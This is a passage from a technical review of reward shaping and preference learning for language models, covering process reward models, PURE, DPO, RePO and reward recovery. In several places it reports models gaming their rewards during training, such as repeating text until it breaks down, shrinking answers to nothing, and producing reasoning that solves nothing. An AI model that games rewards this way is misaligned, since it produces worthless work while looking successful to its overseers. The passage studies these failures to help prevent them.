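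The invariance theorem doesn't cover Delta, which subtracts each step's score from the reward of the step before it. Over a whole solution, the later scores cancel and Delta adds only the first step's score to the success reward, so a method that maximized the total would ignore all later scores. The training update still credits each step for its score because it leaves out rewards given before that step. This omission relies on the usual assumption that a step can't affect earlier rewards, which Delta violates.

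| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Success reward alone | 30.58% |
| With an outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| With summed step scores, first pass | 11.16% |
| With normalized step scores, second pass | 29.66% |
| With normalized step scores, fifth pass | 12.36% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

These results are strong evidence that adding up step scores can ruin training, but much weaker evidence that repaired scores help. The combined method beat the success reward alone by 0.86 points. On the five other models, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the difference on MATH ranged from a gain of 0.68 points to a loss of 0.42. These are single figures without error ranges. The gains were somewhat larger when the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely next token.

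### Progress under another solver

Setlur and colleagues reached a similar design by arguing that a process reward should measure progress, the change in the chance of success from before a step to after it. Progress is an advantage, while the usual process score is an action value, which also reflects how promising the partial solution already was. This difference matters when a search compares steps from different partial solutions. In one of their examples, ranking by action value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising start and discards one that raises it by 0.20 from a weaker start.

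They measure progress under a separate policy μ, called the prover, which tries to complete the solution. The update for the model being trained, π, then weighs each step by

Q_π(s, a) + αA_μ(s, a)

where Q_π comes from the success reward and α sets the influence of the prover.

The prover has to differ from π. If they are the same, the extra term only enlarges the ordinary update, which already depends on the advantage under π. Very strong and very weak provers aren't useful either, because a very strong one succeeds after both good and bad steps and a very weak one fails after both.

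Suppose the model being trained succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% after a bad one, a gap of 15 points. A prover that gets four attempts succeeds 59% and 19% of the time, respectively, which widens the gap to about 40 points. With 100 attempts, it succeeds more than 99% of the time after either step, and the gap almost vanishes. Setlur and colleagues found that a moderate number of attempts worked best, and that a prover weaker than the model could still improve it.

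Delta makes nearly the same update. Its process score is an action value under the completing model. This value differs from that model's advantage only by a term that depends on the prefix, and that term doesn't affect the choice of step. Gao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completing model with eight attempts, so their 1.5-billion-parameter learner in effect had a stronger prover.

The invariance theorem would apply if training added up exact prover advantages over the whole solution. Before the last step, each advantage is a shaping term with V_μ as the potential, and the last one is the success reward minus V_μ of the final prefix. The sum is

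success reward − V_μ(problem)

The prover can't change this sum's ranking of solutions, so it could help only by making credit for individual steps less noisy. But Setlur and colleagues' update treats the prefixes the model reaches as fixed, so each step's A_μ influences only that step, and later advantages don't cancel it.

In the corridor with the side door, going right from cell 1 is worth 1 more than taking the door, but it scores 1.52 lower under a prover that always heads for the door. If α is above about 0.66, the door gets the higher combined weight, and the update pushes even an optimal agent away from the goal. Setlur and colleagues keep Q_π in the formula because following A_μ alone would limit the model to roughly the prover's level.

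In experiments with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, adding trained estimates of the prover's advantage raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards alone and let training use five to six times fewer samples. These improvements are better evidence for step-level credit than the small gains from Clip and Delta, and they fit the view that the advantage is the useful part of a process score.

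### Judging a solution by its weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step scores but doesn't add them. Its method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the lowest score in the solution. Later steps get a return of zero, since they can't affect the minimum.

Suppose the four steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7. The return from the first step is their sum, 1.8, so training encourages the solution even though the third step is a serious mistake. Under PURE, the return from each of the first three steps is −0.6, and the return from the fourth is 0. Adding filler steps that score 0.9 doesn't change the returns from those first three steps.

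PURE gets this effect by reweighting the scores and leaves the rest of the training code unchanged. The reward for step i becomes

exp(−score_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−score_j / T) × score_i

where the sum runs over all steps. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its whole score and the others get nothing.

People already used the minimum step score to choose among finished solutions, and PURE's process reward model, trained on human labels, did this well. On MATH, the test model was right 42.4% of the time with a single sampled solution, 57.4% with a majority vote over 1,024 solutions, and 62.6% when the process reward model chose among the 1,024. Yet training on the sum of the same reward model's step scores collapsed almost at once. Training on the minimum matched the results of training on final-answer checks in about 30% as many training steps. Only the way of combining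 the scores differed, so a useless reward model can't explain the collapse.

In one training example, the solution began with three steps of general thinking, which scored well, followed by six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. Summing the step scores encouraged the thinking and discouraged the calculation, so the model learned to think without solving anything. Using the minimum score instead discouraged all nine steps, with the first wrong step discouraged most.

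Using the minimum step score also creates a bias toward short solutions, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues saw models reduce their answers to a single step or to none. To prevent the single-step case, they changed the baseline that training subtracts from each return.

The invariance theorem covers sums of rewards, so it does not apply to PURE, which maximizes an expected minimum. With this objective, a correct solution with one odd-looking step can score below a wrong one whose steps all look plausible. Mixing in checked answers for 10% of the training problems reduced reward exploitation and produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% on five math benchmarks. However, the answer checker accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and these could make training collapse within five updates.

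### Multiplying chances

Another way to avoid counting success repeatedly is to score each step by a conditional probability. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate h(t), the probability that the reasoning first goes wrong at step t, given that it was sound until then. The probability that it is still sound after t steps is the product

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

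In conditional reward modeling, the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). Logarithms turn products into sums, so the rewards of a solution with T steps add up to log S(T), the log of its estimated chance of being correct. A filler step that can't introduce an error earns zero, and every other step earns a small negative reward.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping, with log S(t) as the potential, and cite the theorem's guarantee. But they set the original reward to zero and leave the potential at its ordinary value when the solution ends. Shaping alone doesn't favor any solution, so the total comes entirely from the potential remaining at the end. In effect, the method is an outcome reward model whose score is divided among the steps, and its safety depends on the accuracy of S(T).

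Adding a success reward doesn't restore the guarantee. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a correct solution with an estimated chance of 0.3 gets 1 + log 0.3 = −0.20. A wrong solution with an estimated chance of 0.9 gets log 0.9 = −0.11, so training pushes the model toward the wrong solution.

The repeat score is a measure of repetition used to detect exploitation. It is calculated by finding the fraction of neighboring word pairs in a response that repeat earlier pairs, doing the same for triples, and taking the higher fraction. It ranges from 0 for no repetition to 1 for almost nothing else. With an ordinary process reward model, the reward rose quickly, the repeat score approached 1 and accuracy fell. In one response, the model repeated the same line about an arithmetic sequence until it was printing fragments of words. With conditional reward modeling, the repeat score stayed low and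 accuracy improved.

All runs in the next table started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, and AIME 2024 contains 30 questions from a high-school competition.

| Training reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 71.6% | 10.0% |
| PURE (minimum) | 76.0% | 26.6% |
| Conditional reward model | 77.8% | 43.3% |
| Checked answers alone | 76.2% | 30.0% |
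| PURE with checked answers | 82.4% | 23.3% |
| Conditional reward model with checked answers | 80.4% | 33.3% |

Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so a few questions can make an impressive difference to the score. Adding checked answers to the conditional reward model lowered its AIME result by three questions, though more accurate feedback should not make a model worse. The MATH500 results are steadier. They show a smaller advantage for the conditional reward model over PURE, and that advantage disappears when both methods also use checked answers.

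Two further tests check which part of the design matters. Replacing log(1 − h) with 1 − h, which makes every step's reward positive, lowered MATH500 accuracy to 71.4%. Taking the logarithm of an ordinary process reward model's scores also gave 71.4%, and responses became much shorter. This fits the theory, because the logarithm of a chance of success is negative, and adding up negative rewards favors stopping early. But responses also became shorter with 1 − h, where positive rewards should have encouraged longer ones, so the sign of the rewards can't explain everything that happened in these runs.

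### When score differences count as shaping

Several systems from 2026 use or propose rewards based on the change in a score. Whether these rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged depends on the training procedure.

The potential at the end of a response can change which policy is best. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on comparisons of reasoning that always reached the right answer, so that its score reflects the quality of the reasoning separately from correctness. If a developer rewarded each step with the change in such a score and kept the final value, the total reward would include that value. Training would then favor well-organized reasoning as well as correct answers. This may be what the developer wants, and the paper reports gains of up to 3.9% from using the score in training. But it is a second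 objective, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, offer a potential that nearly meets the condition by design. Their model predicts how much text remains, on a scale where the exact value is −(1 − γⁿ) with n tokens to go, which is zero when n is zero. However, the network's output stays slightly below zero even at the end of the text, so a developer would have to set the final potential to zero. The researchers discuss using the model for reward shaping but leave reinforcement learning experiments to future work.

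The guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training, as long as the potential subtracted on leaving a state is the one added on entering it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* credits this result to Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko (2012). Scoring each solution with one frozen copy of the model and updating that copy between batches meets the condition. Changing the scorer partway through a solution and then rescoring the current state violates it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns against extending the result to arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

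Many training methods use group normalization, which means they sample several solutions to one problem, subtract the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. If a developer adds correct shaping to the total reward of each solution, every total changes by −Φ(problem). Subtracting the average removes this shared constant, so the update is exactly the same as without shaping. Shaping can then make a difference only if the steps get separate credit.

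Normalizing the step rewards themselves can reintroduce the constant offset. If the average change in score is 0.1 per step, subtracting it lowers the total for a five-step solution by 0.5 and for a ten-step solution by 1, so training favors short solutions. If the average is negative, subtracting it favors long ones. This doesn't apply directly to Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the normalized scores were not differences, but the late collapse there suggests that normalization alone doesn't stop a model from gaining reward by adding steps.

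*TACO*'s normalization already rules out a strict guarantee, and the method also departs from shaping by counting only the change in score around a tool call. It trains a model that can run code on an image, for example to zoom in. It compares the answer the model would give before using the tool with the answer after, scoring a correct answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1. Correcting a wrong answer therefore has a value of 2, while confirming a right one has a value of 0. This part of the reward ignores changes for the worse. Full shaping would also reward the earlier reasoning for reaching the right answer, so the total would be the same whether the model got there before the tool call or after it. *TACO*'s formula instead gives more credit to a model that is wrong at first and then corrects itself than to one that is right throughout. The comparison does remove the benefit of writing the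 final answer early, because doing so would raise both scores.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses the shaping theorem to interpret its method. Lean is a program that checks formal proofs and can identify the first step that contains an error. In a failed proof, steps before the error get one score, and the faulty step and everything after it get another. Kim and Yun compare this to shaping in which the potential is the chance of completing the proof, which drops to zero after an error. In practice, they give each step only its own credit, because adding up later scores made training unstable. The method raised one model's success rate with 64 attempts from 56.7% to 59.2% on the MiniF2F benchmark, but on ProofNet the rate went from 19.1% to 19.0%. The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to these updates, though they also avoid the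 direct incentive to collect points over many steps.

The setup in *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) satisfies the theorem's conditions. Yi and Song train a controller that decides when a language-model agent should search, check its work, revise or submit. They prove that a bonus for a particular action, such as checking, can make unnecessary checks part of the best policy. Their system sets the potential to zero everywhere and learns only from the quality of the finished task.

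## Is it better to act on the learned function directly or to recover a reward?

Clip, Delta and PURE change how training combines step scores, but they still use the scores as rewards. A developer who believes that raters judged decisions can skip this training and have the agent take the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. This needs no planning because each score already accounts for the future, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which action is chosen. A developer who expects the environment to change may prefer to infer the reward behind the raters' choices, then use it to train an agent in the new environment.

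### Turning an advantage into a policy

Acting greedily requires finding the highest-scoring action. That is easy with two options, but a robot arm has infinitely many possible motions and a chatbot has too many possible replies to score each one. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) avoid the search by fitting the policy itself to the comparisons.

Their derivation uses an entropy-regularized agent, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q_soft/α), where α is the weight of the entropy bonus. Scaling these numbers so that they sum to 1 amounts to subtracting the soft state value, V_soft, from Q_soft:

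π*(a | s) = exp((Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))/α) = exp(A*(s, a)/α)

Taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

This A* is the entropy-regularized advantage. It is slightly below zero even for the best action, unless the agent always takes that action, and it approaches the ordinary A* as α shrinks. Putting it into the regret model gives

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(αΣ log π over σ₁ − αΣ log π over σ₂)

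With discounting, each step also has a weight of γᵗ. Training adjusts the policy to lower the usual cross-entropy loss on the raters' choices, without a reward model, value function or reinforcement learning.

Suppose a policy in the corridor goes right 90% of the time in cell 1 and 95% of the time in cell 2. At α = 1, going right twice from cell 1 scores log 0.9 + log 0.95 = −0.16. Going left from cell 2 and then bumping the wall scores log 0.05 + log 0.1 = −5.30. These scores imply that raters choose the first segment more than 99% of the time. If raters choose it only 95% of the time, training makes the policy less deterministic.

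Using probabilities also removes the offset problem. Adding 1 to every log-probability would multiply every probability by about 2.7, so the probabilities would no longer sum to 1. An offset that varies from state to state would also change the sum, so the policy can't contain either kind.

Hejna and colleagues prove that the fitted function is always the optimal advantage for *some* reward, however few comparisons it is fitted to. One such reward is α log π itself. In every state, the highest achievable sum of this reward and the entropy bonus is α log 1 = 0, so looking ahead adds nothing, just as with a reward whose maximum is zero. The paper also proves that with unlimited comparisons from raters who judge by regret with logistic errors, the method learns the optimal policy for the raters' reward.

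With limited data, many policies fit the choices equally well, and some favor actions that appear in no comparison. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by multiplying the rejected segment's log-probabilities by a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5 and α = 1, raising the log-probability of both segments by 1 widens the gap between them after this weighting by 0.5, so training favors policies that keep the recorded actions likely.

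### How direct learning compares with training on the scores

Hejna and colleagues compared the two uses of an advantage on six tasks for a simulated robot arm. For each task, they collected 2,500 episodes from policies that succeeded about half the time, and simulated raters compared 64-step segments by regret. One method learned a policy directly from these comparisons. The other, P-IQL, fitted a reward model as though the raters had judged partial return, so the model approximated A*. It then ran reinforcement learning with that model as the reward.

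When the policies received object positions as numbers and each segment appeared in only one comparison, direct learning did better on five of the six tasks than P-IQL, which treats the learned advantage as a reward. When the policies received camera images, the two methods were about equal with few comparisons. With many comparisons, direct learning did better on four tasks and tied on one. It trained on images in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters. P-IQL also produced working policies, but it took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million parameters.

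The simulated raters followed the regret model exactly, which real people don't. Hejna and colleagues also used four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. Because there were so few comparisons, they first trained a model to predict choices between whole segments and used it to label more pairs. Direct learning scored higher than P-IQL on three datasets, including 109.1 to 88.6 on one hopping dataset, but scored lower on the fourth, 48.3 to 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect the person who labeled the fourth dataset followed planned rules that didn't match regret.

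Learning directly from longer segments also requires knowing the rater's discount factor, because the loss weights each step by γᵗ. Training on an exact A* gives the same optimal policies at any γ, but fitting A* to multi-step comparisons still depends on how the raters discounted.

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, extend the method to safety. Their raters also label each segment safe or unsafe, and they train the policy on preferences under a constraint that makes safe segments likely and unsafe ones unlikely. The usual approach fits a reward model and a cost model, then maximizes reward while limiting cost, but they argue that errors in both models accumulate over long control tasks. In their experiments, their method did better than existing ones, including some that had the true rewards and costs.

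### A language model as an advantage function

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before preference training. With this penalty in place of the entropy bonus, the advantage becomes

A*(s, a) = α log[π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)]

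DPO predicts which of two replies a rater will choose from the difference between their log ratios, where each ratio is the trained model's probability of the reply divided by the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives one reply a probability of 20% and another 10%, and training changes these to 40% and 5%. The log ratios are then log 2 and −log 2, so at α = 1 the predicted probability that a rater chooses the first reply is 80%. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of their method in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state.

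The original derivation of DPO assumed that raters judge replies by reward. For two replies to the same prompt, training would be the same if raters judged by advantage instead, because when each reply is treated as a single action, its reward and advantage differ only by the value of the prompt, which cancels in the comparison.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend the result to single tokens. The state is now the text so far, and the action is the next token. A language model computes a number for each possible token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by the same formula that converts Q_soft into an entropy-regularized policy. Any language model's logits are therefore the optimal action values for some reward. For each token, the log ratio satisfies

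α log[π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and V* as the potential. The log ratios over a complete reply add up to the total reward minus V* of the prompt. The predicted preference between two complete replies to the same prompt is therefore the same whether raters judge by reward or by advantage, so we can't infer from DPO's success on such data which they use. The equivalence fails if the replies start from different prompts or stop before the end.

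A DPO model assigns a score to every token, so Rafailov and colleagues checked whether those scores locate mistakes. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The trained model's scores flagged the incorrect words and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging because the training data compared only whole summaries, but it is a qualitative result from a few examples.

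They also used beam search, which extends several partial replies at each step and keeps the most probable ones. In their analysis, this is equivalent to searching for high reward with an optimal value function. Keeping five partial replies raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-chosen ones by 10 to 15 percentage points. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered that share. Direct methods remove the offset, but a strong enough search can still exploit errors in the learned function.

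The advantage reading also explains why DPO often makes the replies that raters chose less likely. The log ratio can't be positive when averaged over what the reference model would write. For example, if the reference model gives two replies 50% each and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%, the average is −0.22. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen replies first, so the average mostly covers those replies, and their probability has to fall as the trained model moves toward other text. Rafailov and colleagues leave open whether DPO or a separate reward model performs better.

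### When someone else's behavior supplied the data

Whole replies to one prompt hide a problem that appears with partial solutions. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a given optimal policy, the possible action values and rewards have the form

Q*(s, a) = α log[π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] + b(s)

r(s, a) = α log[π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] + b(s) − γE[b(s′)]

where b can be any function of the state. In a one-step problem, two replies to the same prompt share b(s), so it cancels. In a multi-step problem, partial solutions with different text so far have different values of b, and the reward for one step also includes the b of the next state. A method that treats choices as comparisons of reward must therefore fix b somehow. Regret subtracts V*(s), which equals b(s) here, so it doesn't depend on b.

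A second difficulty is that A* scores an action as if optimal behavior followed it, although the recorded agent may have behaved badly. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) call the resulting error likelihood mismatch. In their example, a poor policy does better through one state and an optimal policy does better through another. Without policy labels, the learner treats the conflicting results as chance in the environment and may prefer the wrong state.

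They rewrite the policy-labeled score, in which μ is the policy that produced the segment, in terms of action probabilities:

Q_μ(s, a) − V*(s) = α[log π*(a | s) − D]

D is the expected discounted sum, over later steps, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from μ to π*. This divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The first term scores the action, and the second accounts for what μ will do next. Cho and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier methods on simulated robot tasks.

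Kim and colleagues' method, RePO, applies the same idea to language models, with the log ratio to a reference model in place of log π*. Computing D exactly would require generating many continuations from every step. RePO instead uses the rest of the recorded solution as a single sample and averages over its steps without discounting:

score = α[log(π/π_ref) for this step + average of log(π/μ) over later steps]

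A variant, RePO_det, omits μ for datasets that don't record which model wrote the replies. Both scores only approximate the regret in the theory, because they average over the remaining steps instead of taking a discounted sum.

The next table compares them with DPO and with KTO, which learns from single replies labeled good or bad. Arena-Hard measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's replies to a baseline's. GSM8K contains school math problems, and MATH contains harder ones. The researchers trained on about 16,000 general comparisons for Arena-Hard and 69,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions for math.

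| Model | Method | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | DPO | 23.4% | 77.33% | 53.44% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | KTO | 30.4% | 79.68% | 54.42% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RePO | 27.1% | 80.52% | 54.50% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RePO_det | 26.6% | 80.74% | 54.84% |
| Qwen3-4B | DPO | 44.5% | 87.87% | 56.66% |
| Qwen3-4B | KTO | 63.9% | 90.83% | 67.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | RePO | 60.1% | 90.60% | 65.54% |
| Qwen3-4B | RePO_det | 59.9% | 91.05% | 65.72% |

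RePO beats DPO everywhere in the table, but KTO, which has no regret term, scores best in three of the six comparisons (Arena-Hard for both models and MATH for the larger one). The largest math gap between RePO and DPO is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists DPO at 63.70% on MATH with the 4B model, which would shrink RePO's lead from about 9 points to 2. RePO_det does about as well as RePO, so accurate knowledge of the behavior policy doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

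Another test supports the idea that RePO accounts for what a partial solution still lacks. Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and added up to 30,000 training pairs in which the complete version was preferred. DPO had to learn from such data that an unfinished solution is worse, and the extra pairs raised the smaller DPO model's GSM8K score from 72.55% to 77.71%. They did not improve RePO's score, which went from 80.52% to 80.29%.

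### Asking again as the policy improves

DPO and RePO can learn from a fixed set of comparisons. The *SP3O* algorithm of Assmus and colleagues instead collects new ones throughout training, so raters always judge the current policy or a recent version of it. It repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and cut the recorded behavior into segments of L steps.
2. Show each pair of segments to several raters and count the votes.
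3. Convert the vote share into a difference in score with the inverse of the logistic function. If 41 of 50 raters choose the first segment, the difference is log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52.
4. Make the actions in the higher-scoring segment more likely, in proportion to the difference, and limit how far the policy can move before the next round.

There is no reward or value network to go out of date. Segments that start close to the goal score higher whatever the agent does in them, but this averages out because an action can't affect where its segment started. Assmus and colleagues prove that the expected update points in the same direction as one computed from the true reward if the current policy produced the segments and the raters' forecasts are correct.

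They also bound the error in estimating a policy's value from segments. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most

[1/(1 − γ)] · √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

where N is the total number of steps that raters watch and ν is the largest error in their forecasts. Longer segments reduce the influence of bad forecasts but leave fewer segments to average over. In a simulated running task, the best segment length grew with N, as the bound predicts.

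On three simulated robots, SP3O beat every alternative at the longest time horizon with at least one of the three segment lengths tested. Assmus and colleagues also used comparisons between sentences to train GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. SP3O did better than a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training, and the gap grew with longer texts. All the preferences came from known rewards or an automatic toxicity score. Collecting them from people would be expensive, since the robot experiments used 50 votes per pair and every round of training needs new pairs. None of the alternatives used a learned reward model, so the experiments don't show whether abandoning one is worth that expense.

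### When the environment changes

All these methods learn what to do in the environment where the data came from. Suppose we change the corridor, with its reward of −1 per step, so that "left" in cell 1 leads straight to the goal. Going left from cell 1 now returns −1, while going right twice still returns −2. But the old A* is −1 for going left and 0 for each step right. An agent that acts greedily on the old A* or is trained on it as a reward therefore goes right twice, while an agent trained on the true reward learns to go left.

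Knox and colleagues give this as one reason to want a reward even if people choose by regret. Another is that a reward lets a language model improve from the long-term results of its conversations, rather than from raters' expectations. The first reason matters little within a reply, because the rule for adding a token to a text never changes. It matters more across turns, where users and software tools determine what happens next.

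Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why shaped rewards fail in new environments. A* as a function of state and action contains V* of the state that the action led to in the original environment. If the shaping term instead uses the state that the agent actually reaches, the reward adapts to the new environment. In the changed corridor, the shortcut then earns −1 + V*(goal) − V*(cell 1) = −1 + 0 + 2 = 1, and going right twice earns 0, so the agent goes left.

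A designer can't rely on learning this version from comparisons. In the old corridor, no segment contains a step from cell 1 to the goal, so the comparisons provide no information about that step's reward. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. For any numbers assigned to the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function has those numbers as its average rewards in the new environment but matches the true function's average rewards in the old one.

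This can happen after even a small change. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and its true reward is zero either way. A learned reward of 50 for one state and −50 for the other has the same average. If the probabilities change to 60% and 40%, the average becomes 10, and learned rewards of 5,000 and −5,000 would make it 1,000. Data that give no more information about the reward than a Q function can't rule out these alternatives. The theorem shows which rewards are consistent with the data, not which one a network is likely to learn. It also requires that rewards can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it can't be redistributed across next states, but shaping can still make it depend on the old transition probabilities.

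Fu and colleagues go further and restrict the reward to the current state. Like other adversarial imitation methods, theirs learns from demonstrations with a classifier. Left unrestricted, the function inside the classifier converges to A*, which they call a "heavily *entangled*" reward. They therefore split it into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward and h recovers V*, each up to a constant. The split works because g depends only on the current state, not on the action or the next state, so it can't represent a shaping term. In the corridor, g would be −1 in each cell and 0 at the goal, and an agent trained on it would take the shortcut. The constant still matters in tasks that can end early, so a designer would have to set the absorbing state's reward to zero.

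Two theorems support restricting the learned reward to depend only on the state. The first shows that if such a reward produces the optimal entropy-regularized policy in one environment, it also does so under any other dynamics, provided that the true reward depends only on the state and the training environment allows functions of the current state to be separated from functions of the next one. The second shows that only state-only rewards can transfer to every possible environment. In experiments, rewards learned with this restriction led to optimal or nearly optimal behavior after the environment changed, while rewards learned without it failed. The restriction rules out tasks whose reward depends on the action, such as one in which a robot should use little energy.

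### Working back to the reward

If a network has learned Q*, a designer can recover the reward by rearranging the Bellman equation:

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[V*(s′)]

where V*(s′) is the highest Q* in the next state. In the original corridor, going left in cell 2 has a Q* of −3 and leads to cell 1, where V* is −2, so the reward is −3 + 2 = −1. The other three moves also give −1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards and optimal action values correspond one to one for language-model tokens, where transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting.

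Recovering the reward requires the discount factor and either the old transition probabilities or enough recorded transitions to estimate the average. It also magnifies errors, because it subtracts one large estimate from another. If action values near −100 are each off by 1, a recovered reward of −1 can be off by 2.

The formula doesn't recover the original reward from an advantage. The highest A* in every state is zero, so the formula subtracts nothing and returns A* itself. Recovering the reward also requires V*, which neither regret comparisons nor a policy's probabilities contain. A language model's logits don't supply it either, because adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged but changes the reward that the formula returns. All these rewards are equivalent in the original environment but may not be in a new one.

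The alternative is to fit a reward to the comparisons under the regret model, as Knox and colleagues did in the delivery game. For each candidate reward, the algorithm computes the optimal policy and its advantages, uses the advantages to predict the raters' choices, and adjusts the reward to improve the predictions. Each adjustment can change the optimal policy, so the algorithm must recompute the advantages, in a form that shows how they respond to small changes in the reward.

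Knox and colleagues made this practical in small gridworlds by using successor features, which record how much of each reward feature a policy is expected to collect. A stored policy's value under a new reward can then be computed as a weighted sum, without new training. This requires the reward to be either a weighted sum of known features or a table with one entry per state. Hejna and colleagues call such methods brittle and unsuited to complicated tasks. For a chat model, the algorithm would have to estimate how the best possible assistant would continue each conversation and update that estimate whenever the reward model changed.

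Even a perfect fit might not find a reward that transfers. If the old A* is used as a reward, its optimal advantage is again A*, so it fits regret raters' choices exactly as well as the true reward of −1 per step does. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to reduce this ambiguity. Comparisons from both versions of the corridor would rule out the old A*, because raters would prefer going left in cell 1 once the shortcut existed, while the old A* would still give a higher value to going right.
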